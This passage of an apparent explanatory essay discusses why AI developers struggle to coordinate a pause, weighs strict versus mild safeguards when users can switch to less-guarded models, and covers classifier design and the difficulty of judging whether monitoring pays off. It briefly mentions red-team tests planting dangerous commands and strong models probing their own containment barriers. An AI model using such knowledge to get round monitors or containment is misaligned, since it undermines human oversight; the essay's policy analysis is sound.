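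A joint pause in AI development needs every major developer to agree, so each can veto it, though none can stop a rival from training a model. In Tsebelis's terms, the status quo is rapid development, and these vetoes protect it. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, but Siddiqui reports that agreement might be difficult. A company that refuses to pause keeps its competitive position, while the public bears much of the risk.

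Some 1,386 employees of these companies made a similar diagnosis in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible. Amodei hopes that competition can also spread good practice. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. That may work for practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, but copying a long pause would require far more.

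### When friction is worth its cost

Suppose a strict safeguard prevents 90 per cent of the possible harm from people who keep using an AI model, but drives some users to another model whose safeguards prevent only 20 per cent. A milder safeguard would prevent 70 per cent and drive nobody away. The strict safeguard still prevents more harm overall unless the people who leave account for more than about 29 per cent of the possible harm.

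These figures are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides need to establish. Those who worry about bypass must show that dangerous use moves elsewhere, not just that annoyed customers leave. A few determined criminals could account for most of the danger, so a small number of departures would not be reassuring. Defenders of strict safeguards can reply that a less restricted model may also be less capable, which would limit the damage done by people who switch to it.

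Better design can partly avoid this choice. Anthropic's coding classifier interrupts people less than the old prompts did and catches more dangerous commands. Its revised biology classifier stopped blocking most ordinary health questions. Design helps less when harmless and harmful requests look alike, as they can in virology. Someone then has to check who is asking or accept that some legitimate researchers will go elsewhere.

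Because disasters are rare, it is hard to tell whether the remaining friction is worthwhile. If OpenAI spends a fifth more on computing for monitoring and nothing goes wrong for a year, the monitoring may have prevented a breach or there may have been nothing to catch. A company under pressure could easily mistake that quiet year for proof that it can cut the monitoring. Deliberate tests, such as the dangerous commands that Anthropic slipped into its testers' sessions, are more informative. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them.
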